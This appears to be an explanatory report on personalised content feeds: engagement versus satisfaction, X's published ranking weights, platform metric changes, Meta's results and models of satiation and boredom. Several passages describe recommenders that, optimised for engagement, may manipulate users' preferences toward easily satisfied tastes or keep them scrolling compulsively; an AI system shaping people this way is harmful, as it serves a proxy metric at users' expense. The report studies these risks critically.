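# Personalised AI content feeds: boredom, engagement optimisation and changing tastes

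## The question and the ideas it rests on

A personalised content feed is a continuous stream of items, such as videos, posts, songs or games, that software chooses and orders for one user. TikTok, Instagram and YouTube each have one, and the Netflix homepage is a slower version. The software, which engineers call a recommender, predicts how the user will react to each item it could show, mostly from what that user and similar users did before. It puts the most promising items first, then uses the user's reactions to make its next predictions. Social media alone had more than five billion users in 2024, who spent an average of 151 minutes a day on it, according to *The Paradox of Boredom Economy* (2026), a short philosophy paper on why people keep scrolling.

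The predictions can improve with use, so a system might learn a person's preferences well enough to supply content that person never tires of. In *Entertainment v culture*, the computer scientist Jon McCormack imagined a streaming service built on that hope. A subscriber picks a genre, a director, a few plot devices and some stars, living or dead, waits about five minutes, and watches a film that the service has just made. The service promises "Everybody satisfied, all of the time." It keeps getting better at pleasing the subscriber, who after a while finds the plots formulaic, feels "somehow unfulfilled" and would like to give up the service, but carries on watching.

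### What "never tires" could mean

McCormack's subscriber is a problem for the claim because "never tires of" has at least three meanings. It could mean that people keep using the feed, are not bored while using it, or are glad afterwards that they used it.

Someone opens a short-video app in bed at eleven, intending to watch for ten minutes. The clips absorb her for half an hour. After that hardly anything holds her attention, but she keeps swiping, skipping most clips within seconds, until half past midnight. The company records a ninety-minute session, although she was bored for the last hour of it and wished the next morning that she had slept.

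Other combinations are just as ordinary. A slow film can bore a viewer in the middle and still leave her glad she saw it, while an online quarrel may grip her throughout and leave her annoyed with herself. There is also evidence for the bored scroller. In *Fast-Forward to Boredom*, the psychologists Tam and Inzlicht found that people skip between videos to escape boredom and often end up more bored.

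So evidence about one outcome cannot stand in for evidence about another. Continued use is by far the easiest to observe, because software records it automatically. Measuring boredom or later regret requires asking users or finding a substitute for asking. A feed that people never stopped using would confirm the claim only in its weakest sense, because people can keep using a feed that makes them miserable.

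### Choosing items and making them

Most feeds select and rank items that already exist, and the stock is finite, even if it is large. Netflix, for example, had roughly 7,000 titles available in the United States in October 2025. A generated feed consists of items made by a generative model. In its strongest version, the model makes each item on demand for one viewer.

The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Video Platforms Will Make TikTok Look Tame* reproduces an argument by Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly of OpenAI, that this difference matters a great deal. On a selecting platform, human creators learn what audiences like, slowly and at considerable expense, and a ranking system learns which of their videos to show to whom. Karpathy calls this arrangement a very poor optimiser. A video generator is a neural network, so engineers can improve it by gradient descent, adjusting its internal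 numbers in small steps, each in the direction that raises a chosen score. The score could be watch time, advertising clicks or the widening of the viewer's pupils. Karpathy adds that repeatedly rewriting the generator's instructions, without changing the network, might already be powerful enough.

This is a forecast about what optimisation could do, and the scores it mentions are all ones a machine can record about a viewer, not the viewer's own opinion the next day. Karpathy seems to see this gap, and doubts that people will like what "optimal" turns out to be. The Algorithmic Bridge goes further and predicts that daily viewing among young people could rise from three hours to twelve, but offers no data for the figure.

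McCormack points out that production costs have always limited how closely a company can fit its catalogue to one person, and that a cheap generator would remove this limit. But that might not prevent boredom, because people may tire even of things in endless supply.

### The basic terms

*Engagement* is recorded behaviour, such as clicks, watch time, likes, shares and return visits. People who run platforms often treat return visits separately, as *retention*. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a paper by platform staff and academics, distinguishes engagement, which is something a user does to an item, from retention, which measures the active choice to use the platform at all.

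A *revealed preference* is inferred from what a person does, and a *stated preference* is what the person reports when asked. A man who opens celebrity gossip every morning but says in a survey that he wants more local news has revealed one preference and stated another. Neither is a fully reliable guide to what he wants. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) note that inferring preferences from choices goes wrong because people lack the time, knowledge and consistency of a perfectly rational chooser, while answers to questions can be dishonest and can change with the wording. Recommenders rely heavily on behaviour. Franklin and colleagues report that the industry has largely dropped systems built on users' ratings because those systems predict behaviour less well. Even so, five of the seven platforms at the workshop behind the paper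 by Cunningham and colleagues said they already used surveys about individual items.

*Satiation* means enjoying one kind of content less after repeated exposure. *Desire over Time* (Redden, 2015), a review of the psychology, treats it as close to universal, with exceptions such as drug addiction and the growing pleasure people can take in something unfamiliar. Samsun Knight, who studies marketing at the University of Toronto, described a typical case to Dolan (2026) in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*. Spotify kept recommending the same songs Knight loved until Knight could not stand them.

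People usually recover from satiation after a break, but how quickly they recover varies widely. In experiments that Redden reviews, people who ate the same macaroni and cheese once a week for five weeks showed no satiation. People who heard the chorus of a favourite song twenty times had apparently recovered little of their enjoyment three weeks later.

*Boredom* is a state of the person rather than a fact about one kind of content. Eastwood and colleagues (2012), in *The Unengaged Mind*, define it as "the aversive experience of wanting, but being unable, to engage in satisfying activity". A traveller at an airport gate is bored if none of the many unread articles on her phone will hold her attention, even though she hasn't had too much of anything. A listener can also be sick of one song without being bored, because another is playing. A feed might therefore limit satiation by rotating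 what it shows and still leave its users bored.

*Taste change* is a change in what a person likes. Knight gives the example of hip-hop, which many listeners raised on rock found abrasive at first and came to love only after hearing a lot of it. Taste change is easy to confuse with a change in the recommender's estimate of that person's taste. If a lifelong jazz listener joins a music service and her feed is full of jazz a fortnight later, the estimate has changed but her taste has not. The two can look identical in the records, which show more and more jazz in both cases. Satiation can also look like taste change, but the old enjoyment returns after a break.

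### The critique

Critics of engagement-driven feeds bring two charges, and they are separate enough that one could hold without the other.

One of these ideas is that engagement is a poor measure of what users want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, illustrate this with a bowl of potato chips. A guest at a party absent-mindedly eats nearly all of them. The host sees the empty bowl, concludes that the guest loves chips, and refills it. The host may be right, or the guest may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away, in which case the refill makes things worse. If the bowl had held salad, a refill might have been welcome. The host cannot tell these cases apart by looking only at how much the guest eats.

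Many complaints about social media concern companies that profit at their users' expense. Kleinberg and colleagues instead assume a platform that sincerely wants its users to be happy, and their argument depends on this assumption. They show that the platform can still fail its users because it infers what they want from what they do. More engagement sometimes means happier users and sometimes unhappier ones, depending on the content. The paper does not conclude that engaging content is bad, or that a feed should avoid everything that appeals to impulse.

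Some support for this charge comes from the industry. Cunningham and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, as saying in 2018 that people engage more with content as it approaches the limit of what the rules allow, even when they say afterwards that they do not like it. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults in the United States, treats the gap between what people say they prefer and what they engage with as established, and proposes ranking by stated preference to complement ranking by engagement.

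The other charge is that a system which learns tastes may also shape them. What people see influences what they come to like, so any recommender will have some effect of this kind. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, add an argument about incentives. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, for instance because more content exists for them. If a company builds its recommender to maximise engagement over many future sessions and not only the next click, moving a user towards an easily satisfied taste raises the total. Training will then favour choices that move users this way, even if no engineer intends it. The usual measurements would not reveal the problem, because a user whose preferences the system had completely overwritten would still count as a success as long as she stayed engaged. When Carroll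 and colleagues wrote, nobody had measured how far this happens in practice.

This second charge is a problem for the wording of the claim. "Learns a person's preferences well enough" suggests that her preferences stay fixed while the system learns them. If they can change, a feed could reach the point where she never tires of it partly by making her easier to satisfy. Asking her would not fully settle the matter, since she might sincerely approve of her new tastes. Franklin and colleagues therefore argue that it also matters what people want their own preferences to be and which ways of acquiring preferences they would accept.

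Shaping could also make the claim false. Knight's *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job* describes a mathematical model in which a recommender that predicts current taste very accurately makes listeners tire of old favourites and never gives unfamiliar styles enough exposure for listeners to come to like them. The model involved no human participants, so it shows how a feed could grow stale but not how often this happens.

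### The defence

The case for personalised feeds begins with the fact that nobody has to open them. Zuckerberg made this case under oath in February 2026, at a Los Angeles trial over whether Meta's platforms deliberately addict and harm children. *Zuckerberg on whether addictive things get used more* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that he said Meta had moved away from goals for time spent and towards usefulness, and that he defended the basic assumption that "if something is valuable, people will use it more". Mark Lanier, the plaintiff's lawyer, asked whether people tend to use a thing more if it is addictive. "I'm not sure what to say to that," Zuckerberg answered, adding that he did not think it applied. The exchange shows the weak point of the argument, which is that both value and compulsion predict heavy use, so a jury cannot tell from the amount of use which is at work.

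There is little doubt that people use ranked feeds more than chronological ones. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Facebook and Instagram moved some users to largely chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over the following three months. They also report that several platforms have kept groups of users on such feeds for long periods, and that these users came back less often, a difference that lasted months or years. The ordinary feeds in these comparisons used many signals besides predicted engagement, so the extra use is not all due to engagement ranking.

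Personalisation is also useful because nobody can look through thousands of titles to find the few they would enjoy. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, estimated its value at Netflix. They fitted a model of viewing choices to the records of two million users, checked it against a randomised experiment, and calculated what would happen if Netflix replaced its recommender with a cruder one.

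| Replacement for the current recommender | Estimated change in engagement |
|---|---|
| Netflix's general approach of ten years earlier (matrix factorisation) | −4% |
| The same popular titles for everyone | −12% |
| Random recommendations | −16% |

The researchers also asked why people who are recommended a title are so much more likely to watch it than an average user who is not. About 51% of the difference came from people already being inclined to watch the title, 42% from the recommendation reaching people on whom it had an unusually large effect, and only 7% from the basic effect of showing a title to anyone. These figures count against the view that a feed merely pushes titles on passive viewers. The gains were largest for moderately popular titles, which appeal strongly to some people but not to most. However, the outcome measured throughout is viewing. Zielnicki and colleagues,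 most of them Netflix employees, expect higher retention to reflect some benefit to users, but they decline to say precisely how much the recommendations are worth to them.

Defenders can reply that a company which made its users miserable would eventually lose them. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified at the same trial that profiting by harming people's well-being is bad for the company in the long run. One Facebook experiment fits that view. The company removed some quality controls, chiefly those against clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements, from the feeds of randomly chosen users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

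Return visits are probably better evidence for the defence than long sessions are. In Kleinberg and colleagues' account, impulse keeps a person watching once she has started, but her more considered self decides whether to open the app, and decides against it if she expects the visit to be a waste. On this view, someone who comes back week after week has judged the feed worth her time, even counting the evenings she regrets. The inference fails to the extent that opening the app is a habit. *The Paradox of Boredom Economy* argues that it is, because past rewards train attention so that a bored person turns to the phone automatically, before weighing the alternatives.

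## How a feed turns behaviour into a ranking

When someone opens a feed, the software has a fraction of a second to pick a screenful of items from millions. It gathers candidates, predicts how the user would react to each one, combines the predictions into a single score, applies further rules, and records what the user does to use next time. Most large platforms work roughly this way. X (formerly Twitter) is the easiest to examine because it has published code for its "For You" feed and an explanation of how the parts fit together (X, 2026).

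### From millions of posts to one screen

When a user opens X, the system looks up their recent activity and the accounts they follow. It then collects candidate posts from a store of recent posts by those accounts and from the rest of the platform. The rest of the platform has far too many posts to examine closely, so X uses a quick test of similarity. One neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and another turns each post into a list of the same length. The system multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the results to get a similarity score.

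With two-number lists, a user at (0.9, 0.1) and a post at (0.8, 0.3) score 0.72 + 0.03 = 0.75 when the matching numbers are multiplied and the results added. A post at (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.18, so the first post is the better candidate. Even the miniature model that X released for demonstration uses lists of 256 numbers. This search for candidates finds a few thousand posts, according to *X just open sourced its algorithm* by the newsletter writer helloai.

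X then removes duplicates, old posts, the woman's own posts and posts she has already seen. It also removes posts from accounts she has blocked or muted, and posts containing words she has muted.

For each post that remains, a second model estimates how likely she is to react in each of fifteen ways. Eleven are signs of interest: liking, replying to, reposting, quoting, clicking on, sharing or lingering over the post, watching its video, enlarging its photo, looking at the author's profile and following the author. The other four are signs of dislike: pressing "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post.

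The model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and its main input is the sequence of her past reactions. Engineers used to design many of a recommender's inputs by hand, for instance by writing a formula for how close two users are. X reports that it has removed all of its hand-designed inputs and most of its rules of thumb, and relies on the transformer to find useful patterns in users' histories.

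X also prevents the model from comparing candidates with one another. A post gets the same score for a given user whatever else is in the batch, so X can store the score and reuse it. However, the score cannot reflect whether a post repeats the one above it.

The next step combines the predictions into one number:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each *p* is the predicted probability of one reaction, and each *w* is the weight the company gives that reaction. Liking and sharing have positive weights, while blocking and reporting have negative ones, which lower a post's ranking. A term can also be an expected amount, such as seconds of viewing. In 2021, The New York Times described an internal TikTok document with a formula of the same form, which added up predictions for likes, comments, playing time and whether the user would play the video.

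Sorting by this score alone could fill the screen with posts from one prolific author, so X lowers the scores of posts from repeated authors. This is one of several kinds of rule that platforms use to space out similar items. X also adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow. It then sorts the posts, keeps the top ones, and removes any that are spam, violent or deleted. A separate component places the advertisements.

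These rules can override the weighted sum. X would remove a gory video even if it had a high predicted chance of being watched to the end. The code for this filtering became public in August 2026, according to *Auf GitHub*, a German news report by Pensler.

Finally, the company records what the user did and adds it to the history that the model takes as input, so the feed can change within minutes even though the model has not. In a slower process, engineers also retrain the model on the accumulated records of many users, which changes how it interprets everyone's history. PYMNTS's *Meta’s AI Is Delivering but Comes With a Hefty Price Tag*, a report on the company's results for the first quarter of 2026, says that Meta now trains its models on longer records of what each user watches, clicks and skips.

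A user can react only to what the system shows her, so a post she never sees produces no evidence about whether she would have liked it. If an early guess that she dislikes opera keeps opera out of her feed, nothing in her records will correct the guess. Engineers can reduce this problem by *exploration*, which means deliberately showing some items the system is unsure about.

The records also don't show why the woman reacted as she did, just as an empty bowl doesn't show the party host why guests ate the chips. Of X's fifteen reactions, "not interested" comes closest to a direct statement of what she wants, but she has to go out of her way to press that button.

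### What the weights decide

A feed's ranking depends heavily on its weights. For example, a simplified video feed might score each clip by the predicted number of seconds the user will watch, plus *w* times the probability that she shares it.

| | Expected viewing | Chance of a share | Score if w = 100 | Score if w = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A | 30 seconds | 1% | 31 | 34 |
| Clip B | 20 seconds | 5% | 25 | 40 |

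Clip A comes first when the weight is 100, and clip B comes first when it is 400. The order flips at 250, where both clips score 32.5. A company that sets the weight at 250 treats one share as worth 250 seconds of viewing, or a little over four minutes.

The viewer and the clips are the same in both cases, and the predictions could be perfect in both. A larger model with more data might improve the estimates of 30 seconds and 5%, but it would not determine how many seconds a share is worth. Somebody at the company has to decide that, based on what they consider a good result. The decision also covers only the reactions that the company has chosen to predict. If the user would be glad tomorrow to have watched a third clip, but would neither watch it for long nor share it, no value of *w* will bring it to the top.

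X published its ranking formula in May 2026 without the working weights, which it added on 13 August. In the Russian news report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, Antipov (2026) reports that copying a post's link counts forty times as much as liking it. The article describes the August release as much more substantial than X's previous ones, with bonuses for new authors, penalties for negative reactions and measures against a monotonous feed.

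The formula multiplies each action's weight by the probability that the user will take that action. Copying a link has forty times the weight of a like, but people do it much less often, so copied links do not necessarily dominate the ranking. If a user had a 4% chance of liking a post and a 0.1% chance of copying its link, the two terms would add the same amount to the score.

According to helloai, the ranker that Twitter used in 2023 gave a report a weight of about −369 and a reply that the post's author then engaged with a weight of +75. A like had a weight of 0.5. Twitter's engineers wrote in their code notes that they originally set the weights so that each reaction contributed about equally on average, and had adjusted them periodically since to improve the platform's overall metrics.

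The feed therefore has two levels of objective. The score ranks posts, and the company uses a broader measurement, such as how many people return each day, to judge its formula for the score. Companies typically try a new set of weights on a random group of users and keep it if the broader measurement improves. Advertising gives them a reason to care about time spent and return visits in particular. Messing explains in *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* that people who find the feed engaging stay longer and see more advertisements, and that their activity supplies data for choosing better-targeted ones.

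Published code is only a partial guide to how a feed ranks posts. Messing found no sign that Twitter's 2023 release was inauthentic, but judged it heavily redacted and incomplete, and doubted that outsiders could learn much from it. Elon Musk, who owns X, promised to keep that code up to date, but the company never updated it, according to Social Media Today. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) records a new promise in January 2026 to release code every four weeks with notes on what had changed. Substantial updates followed in May and August. Even with up-to-date code, an outsider could not rebuild someone's feed, because the predictions depend on users' private histories and a full-sized trained model, and the model X supplied in May was a miniature.

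### How platforms changed what they count

Companies have revised their objectives several times, usually because a measurement that once went along with good content stopped doing so.

YouTube at first favoured videos that people were likely to click on. People click before they have seen any of the video, so ranking by clicks favoured appealing titles and thumbnails, and uploaders learned to promise more than their videos delivered. A viewer who left after ten seconds counted as much as one who stayed to the end. In 2012 YouTube began ranking by watch time instead. Views immediately fell by 20%, according to a 2021 post on the recommendation system by Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering at the company. YouTube accepted the loss because it believed the remaining views were more valuable to viewers.

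Ranking by watch time made misleading thumbnails less profitable, but it favours long videos over short ones that serve the viewer better. It also counts an hour the viewer regretted the same as an hour the viewer valued. To address this, YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and treats the time as "valued" only if the rating is four or five. Few people answer, so YouTube trains a model to predict the ratings everyone else would have given. The weighted sum can then include the predicted rating like any other reaction.

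In January 2018, Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would change its feed to favour posts likely to start conversations among friends and family, which the company called "meaningful social interactions". He wrote that posts from businesses and the media had crowded out personal ones, and that passive reading and watching seemed to be worse for people than interacting with others. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. Internal documents that the Wall Street Journal reported on in 2021 suggested that the company also had a commercial worry, because users had been commenting less and posting less of their own material.

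According to the same documents, a like earned a post one point, a simple reshare five, and a substantial comment thirty, whether or not the comment was friendly. Facebook's researchers warned that publishers and political parties were turning to sensational and divisive posts because those drew the most response. The company had also given every emoji reaction, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like. It reduced the angry face's weight in stages and set it to zero in 2020, the Washington Post reported.

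In each case the measurement was probably a reasonable sign of quality when the company adopted it. It became less reliable once creators could gain an audience by prompting the measured behaviour in some easier way than making good content. Survey answers are harder to exploit like this, but creators can presumably learn what gets five stars too.

Platforms have mostly added new measurements to old ones instead of replacing them, so a modern feed still predicts clicks and viewing as well as newer measures. A platform's stated goal can also differ from what its formula measures. Musk has said since 2022 that X should maximise "unregretted" time, but none of the fifteen reactions in the May 2026 code records regret. The closest, pressing "not interested", applies to a single post rather than to the time someone spent on the feed.

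### Language models that interpret posts

A traditional recommender can rank a video well without information about what it shows, using only the fact that people with histories similar to the user's watched it to the end. This doesn't work for a video uploaded a minute ago, because nobody has watched it yet.

Large language models can get round this problem by describing an item before anyone has reacted to it. During Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), chief financial officer Susan Li said that a language model now processes every public post in Instagram's main feed and every public Reel (short video). It analyses each one for characteristics ranging from topic to tone, and Meta can use the results for ranking and for enforcing its content rules. If the model labels a new clip as a quiet woodworking demonstration, for example, the ranker can show it first to people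 who finish similar clips. Li added that agents built on language models help Meta's engineers evaluate content quality, detect trends and test ranking changes.

More than half of the posts Instagram recommended in its main feed in the second quarter of 2026 were less than a day old, over twice the share a year earlier. Li credited faster infrastructure and better modelling of new videos. This matters for boredom because a feed that can accurately match today's uploads to users has far more posts to show them that they haven't seen.

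Zuckerberg told investors that language models can help Meta understand why content is compelling and what people's goals are when they open its apps. Information about goals could help a great deal if Meta used it to choose the ranking's objective. But a richer description of a clip only makes the predictions more accurate. It does not by itself change the objective, because the weights still determine which predicted reactions count.

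Language models also give users a new way to say what they want. Instagram has a page where people can adjust their recommendations by typing instructions in ordinary words, and Facebook has a similar feature. These features bring stated preferences into the ranking, at least for people who find and use them.

X uses automated classifiers to detect spam, categorise posts and enforce its policies. It calls its ranking model "Grok-based" because its engineers adapted the design of Grok-1, a language model from Musk's company xAI, but they describe the model as learning from sequences of engagement rather than evaluating the content of posts. *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, a commentary from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, called Grok's role in prioritising posts unclear and expressed doubt that publishing part of the code would clarify it.

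Other changes affect the scoring step. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta offers insights on individual platform growth*, reports that in the third quarter of 2026 Instagram upgraded its system to rank sequences of Reels together instead of evaluating each one separately. X cannot do this in its main score because it scores each candidate independently of the others. A system that evaluates sequences can account for how one clip affects viewers' response to the next. It might place a slower clip after three frantic ones because the combination keeps people watching longer, even if a fourth frantic clip would have scored higher alone.

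Meta is also working on recommenders built around language models from the start. Its advertising system already uses one to help pick candidates. The model reasons about the advertisements and the user's preferences together instead of scoring every possible advertisement separately.

### What Meta's figures measure

Meta publishes some figures on the results of this work every quarter. Meta's *2026* (2026), a company post about its plans and recent performance, covers the end of 2025. In that period, changes to Threads, its text-based network, raised the time people spent there by 20%. The figures for Facebook and Instagram follow.

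| Quarter | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | Ranking changes raised views of ordinary feed and video posts on Facebook by 7% | Meta |
| Q1 2026 | Video time on Facebook grew by more than 8%, the largest quarterly gain in four years | PYMNTS |
| Q2 2026 | Time spent on Instagram grew by a double-digit percentage in a year, and video time on Facebook by 9% | Meta |
| Q2 2026 | One Reels ranking release raised sessions on Instagram by 0.15% | Meta |
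| Q3 2026 | Time per Instagram user reached a record, and ranking changes raised time on Reels by more than 4% | Hutchinson |

Growth over a whole year has many causes, including new features, new users and news events, although Li attributed most of Instagram's increase to better recommendations. The results of individual ranking changes are better evidence about ranking. They suggest that prediction can still improve, even at a company that has worked on it for well over a decade. A better-chosen feed could still get more of people's time.

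The 0.15% increase in sessions is much smaller than the other figures, though it came from what Li described as the largest improvement to Reels ranking that Meta had ever shipped in a single release. Instagram has two billion daily users, so even if each opened the app only once a day, 0.15% would be three million extra openings a day. If opening the app is a more considered choice, as Kleinberg and colleagues suppose, then the release gave people only slightly more reason to open it.

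These figures all measure use rather than satisfaction. Li told investors that reshares and time spent "are both strong indicators of better content-to-user matching". They may be, but time spent also rises with compulsion, as Lanier implied when questioning Zuckerberg. In that testimony, five months before Li's remarks, Zuckerberg had said that Meta no longer pursued goals for time spent. The two statements do not strictly conflict, because a company can report a number to investors without building its ranking to maximise it. Still, time spent features prominently in the results Meta gives investors as evidence that its ranking has improved.

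## Why people tire of content, and how far a feed can prevent it

If a ranker scores each clip separately, the feed can be dull even when every score is accurate. Someone who loves cooking videos might happily watch any one of twenty, but she probably won't enjoy all twenty in a row. How easily a feed can prevent this depends largely on how long her enjoyment takes to recover. A day of other videos may be enough if she has just seen too many cooking clips this evening, but recovery could take years if she has tired of a style of music after years of hearing it. A company that judges its ranking by monthly results will struggle to notice such slow changes.

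### A model of satiation and rest

*Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple mathematical model of the short-term case. In a "bandit" problem, named after slot machines, a player repeatedly chooses one of several options and receives a reward each time. The standard version gives each option a fixed average reward. In the paper's version, each option is a type of content, such as cooking clips, and its reward falls each time the feed shows it and recovers while the feed shows something else.

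Each type has a base value *b*, which is its reward when the viewer is fresh. It also has a level of satiation *s*, which starts at zero. After each step, a fraction γ of the satiation remains:

s(next) = γ × (s + 1) if the feed has just shown this type

s(next) = γ × s if the feed has just shown another type

The reward for showing the type is *b* − λ*s*, where λ is how strongly satiation reduces the viewer's enjoyment. The full model also adds random noise to satiation, because people's moods vary for reasons unrelated to the feed.

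Suppose γ is 0.5, λ is 3, and cooking clips have a base value of 10. The first clip is worth 10. Satiation then rises to 0.5, so the second is worth 8.5, the third 7.75 and the fourth about 7.4. If the feed shows nothing else, the reward settles at 7, because satiation levels off at 1, where another clip leaves it unchanged (0.5 × (1 + 1) = 1).

Now suppose the viewer also likes football clips, but less, with a base value of 8. If the feed alternates the two, satiation with each type settles at one third just before it is shown, rises to two thirds afterwards, and halves again after one step of rest. Cooking clips are then worth 9 and football clips 7, an average of 8. This is better than showing only cooking clips, even though the viewer likes football less. The football clips are worth no more than stale cooking clips would have been, so the whole gain comes from giving cooking a rest.

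| What the feed shows | Long-run average reward per step |
|---|---|
| Cooking every time | 7.00 |
| Cooking and football in turn | 8.00 |
| Two cooking clips, then one football clip | 8.05 |
| Five types in rotation, each with a base value of 10 | 9.90 |

The last row matters most for whether a feed could hold someone's attention indefinitely. In this model, a viewer with five equally strong and separate interests would lose almost nothing to satiation, while a viewer with only one would lose nearly a third of her enjoyment, however well the system predicted her reactions. Real recovery can also be much slower than the halving at each step in this example. The people in Redden's review who heard a chorus twenty times had hardly recovered three weeks later.

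### When a feed needs to plan ahead

A recommender that treated the values 10 and 8 as fixed for this viewer would show cooking clips forever. It could do better without planning ahead, by tracking satiation and always showing the clip worth most at that moment, which computer scientists call a *greedy* policy. With these numbers, a greedy feed settles into showing two cooking clips and then one football clip. It switches after the second cooking clip because a third would be worth 7.43 and a football clip 7.57. This pattern is worth slightly more than strict alternation.

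Liu and colleagues prove that the greedy policy is the best possible when all types have the same base value, lose it equally fast and recover it equally fast, with no random noise. The feed then cycles through the types in a fixed order. It doesn't need an estimate of how fast the viewer tires, since the type shown least recently is always the best choice.

Planning can become worthwhile when the types differ. Suppose, in a small example built using Liu and colleagues' method, that the feed has three slots to fill, γ is 0.5 and λ is 1. The base value is 5.75 for the viewer's favourite type and 5 for the alternative.

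- The greedy feed shows the favourite for 5.75, then shows it again because 5.25 beats 5. In the last slot both types are worth 5, so the total is 16.
- A feed that plans ahead shows the favourite for 5.75, then the alternative for 5, then the favourite again. After its rest the favourite is worth 5.5, so the total is 16.25.

The greedy feed gained a quarter of a point in the second slot and lost half a point in the third. Such losses are small here, but they recur and depend on the content. In an example from Liu and colleagues, many people can enjoy tacos two days in a row but need a longer break between trips to a steakhouse.

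Checking every possible sequence is impractical for a long feed, since ten types and twenty slots already give 10²⁰ sequences. Liu and colleagues therefore study a system that plans a limited number of steps, follows the plan, and plans again. They prove a limit on how much it can lose compared with perfect planning. With γ at 0.5 and λ at 3, a feed of 10,000 items planned 100 at a time would lose at most 0.06 points per item, on the scale where a fresh cooking clip is worth 10. A feed can therefore handle this kind of tiring well without planning a viewer's whole future, as long as it plans far ahead compared with the time she takes to recover.

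A real system also has to learn how quickly a user tires. It can't observe satiation directly, only the user's reactions to what it shows. Liu and colleagues' learning method first shows each type of content repeatedly and records how the reward falls, then uses the estimates to plan. This repetition bores the user a little, though a large platform could presumably avoid some of it by borrowing estimates from similar users.

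For a single sitting, an even simpler method may be enough. *Fatigue-Aware Bandits for Dependent Click Models* (Cao, Sun and colleagues, 2020) multiplies each item's relevance by a discount that depends on how many items of the same type the user has already seen. Suppose three cooking clips have relevance 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 for a user, two football clips have 0.6 and 0.4, and the discounts for the first, second and third item of a type are 1, 0.7 and 0.5. The cooking clips then score 0.90, 0.56 and 0.35, and the football clips 0.60 and 0.28. Sorting by score puts the first football clip second, although all three cooking clips are more relevant.

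Cao and colleagues prove that sorting items this way gives the most expected clicks, even though users in their model can leave at any point and are more likely to leave after an item they don't like. Planning ahead is unnecessary because a pause doesn't restore a user's interest in this model. The discount depends on the number of earlier items but not on how long ago they appeared, which is reasonable for ten minutes of scrolling but not for a month.

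The same paper distinguishes weariness caused by irrelevant recommendations from boredom caused by too many similar ones. Better prediction clearly helps with irrelevance, but it can also make boredom worse. Unless the recommender ranks repetitive items lower, it will show a viewer more of her favourite topic as its estimate of that topic becomes more certain.

### Repetition on real video apps

The largest set of figures on whether people on real feeds react this way comes from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CIRS*, examined the records of 7,176 users from 5 to 11 August 2020. Together, these users watched 3.1 million different videos a total of 34.2 million times, or about 680 views per person per day. Each video had between one and four of 31 category tags.

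The researchers, several of them Kuaishou employees, treated the share of a video's length that a user watched and the time she spent in its comments section as signs of satisfaction. They grouped the views by how many videos with the same tag the user had watched within an hour, and by how long it had been since her last one. By these measures, satisfaction fell as the number of similar videos rose and as the gap between them shortened.

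Chance is an unlikely explanation, since even the group at 50 similar videos an hour contained 31,277 views. Gao and colleagues conclude that the data prove their hypothesis that repetition lowers satisfaction. That is too strong, because users weren't randomly assigned to see more or less of the same thing. Fifty videos in an hour leaves at most 72 seconds for each on average, so the most repetitive hours come partly from people who were flicking through everything quickly. They might have watched only a small share of each video whatever its topic. A bias in the other direction is also likely, because Kuaishou presumably shows more cooking to people who love cooking, and their enthusiasm would hide some of the effect of repetition. The pattern fits the satiation model, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

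Gao and colleagues then built a recommender around the idea. It divides a user's estimated interest in a video by 1 plus an "overexposure" term, so an interest of 0.8 becomes a predicted satisfaction of 0.4 when overexposure reaches 1. The term adds up the effects of earlier videos in the session, giving more weight to similar and recent ones. It is also larger for people who tire easily and for content that wears out quickly. Gao and colleagues suggest that a pop song might wear out faster than a piece of classical music.

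The researchers trained the system by reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries many choices and learns which ones bring the highest total reward over time. In tests on simulated users, it produced more total satisfaction than rival systems did. The researchers had programmed these users to get bored of repetition and quit. The tests are therefore evidence that, if real people behave this way, a recommender that models boredom can keep them satisfied for longer.

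Engineers at TikTok had come to the same view of repetition. The engineering team in Beijing wrote "TikTok Algo 101", the internal document with the formula for likes, comments and playing time, to explain the system to non-technical staff. The journalist Ben Smith reported in *How TikTok reads your mind* that the document gave the algorithm four goals: value to the user, long-term value to the user, value to creators and value to the platform.

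The engineers wrote that a user who keeps getting one kind of video, even a kind he likes, "would quickly get bored and close the app", according to Business Insider's *TikTok keeps the videos on your home page diverse* (2021). They said a run of similar videos is worth less to the viewer than the sum of what each would be worth alone. We Got This Covered's *How does the TikTok algorithm work?* quotes a passage about the opposite effect, in which some creators use running jokes and references that make sense only to people who have seen their other videos, so the videos are worth more together than apart. A formula that scores one video at a time therefore overvalues the similar videos and undervalues the ones that build on each other.

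According to Popular Science's *A look inside TikTok’s seemingly all-knowing algorithm*, the document proposed a correction for each: a boost for creators the user already seems to like, and a daily limit on videos with the same tags. The engineers also suggested "forced recommendation", or inserting videos of other kinds into the feed. TikTok confirmed that the document was authentic, and a spokesperson told Business Insider that "too much of anything" did not fit the experience the company wanted to create. In a public post quoted by IPS News, TikTok acknowledged the risk of "an increasingly homogenous stream of videos" and said that the feed generally would not show two videos in a row with the same sound or creator.

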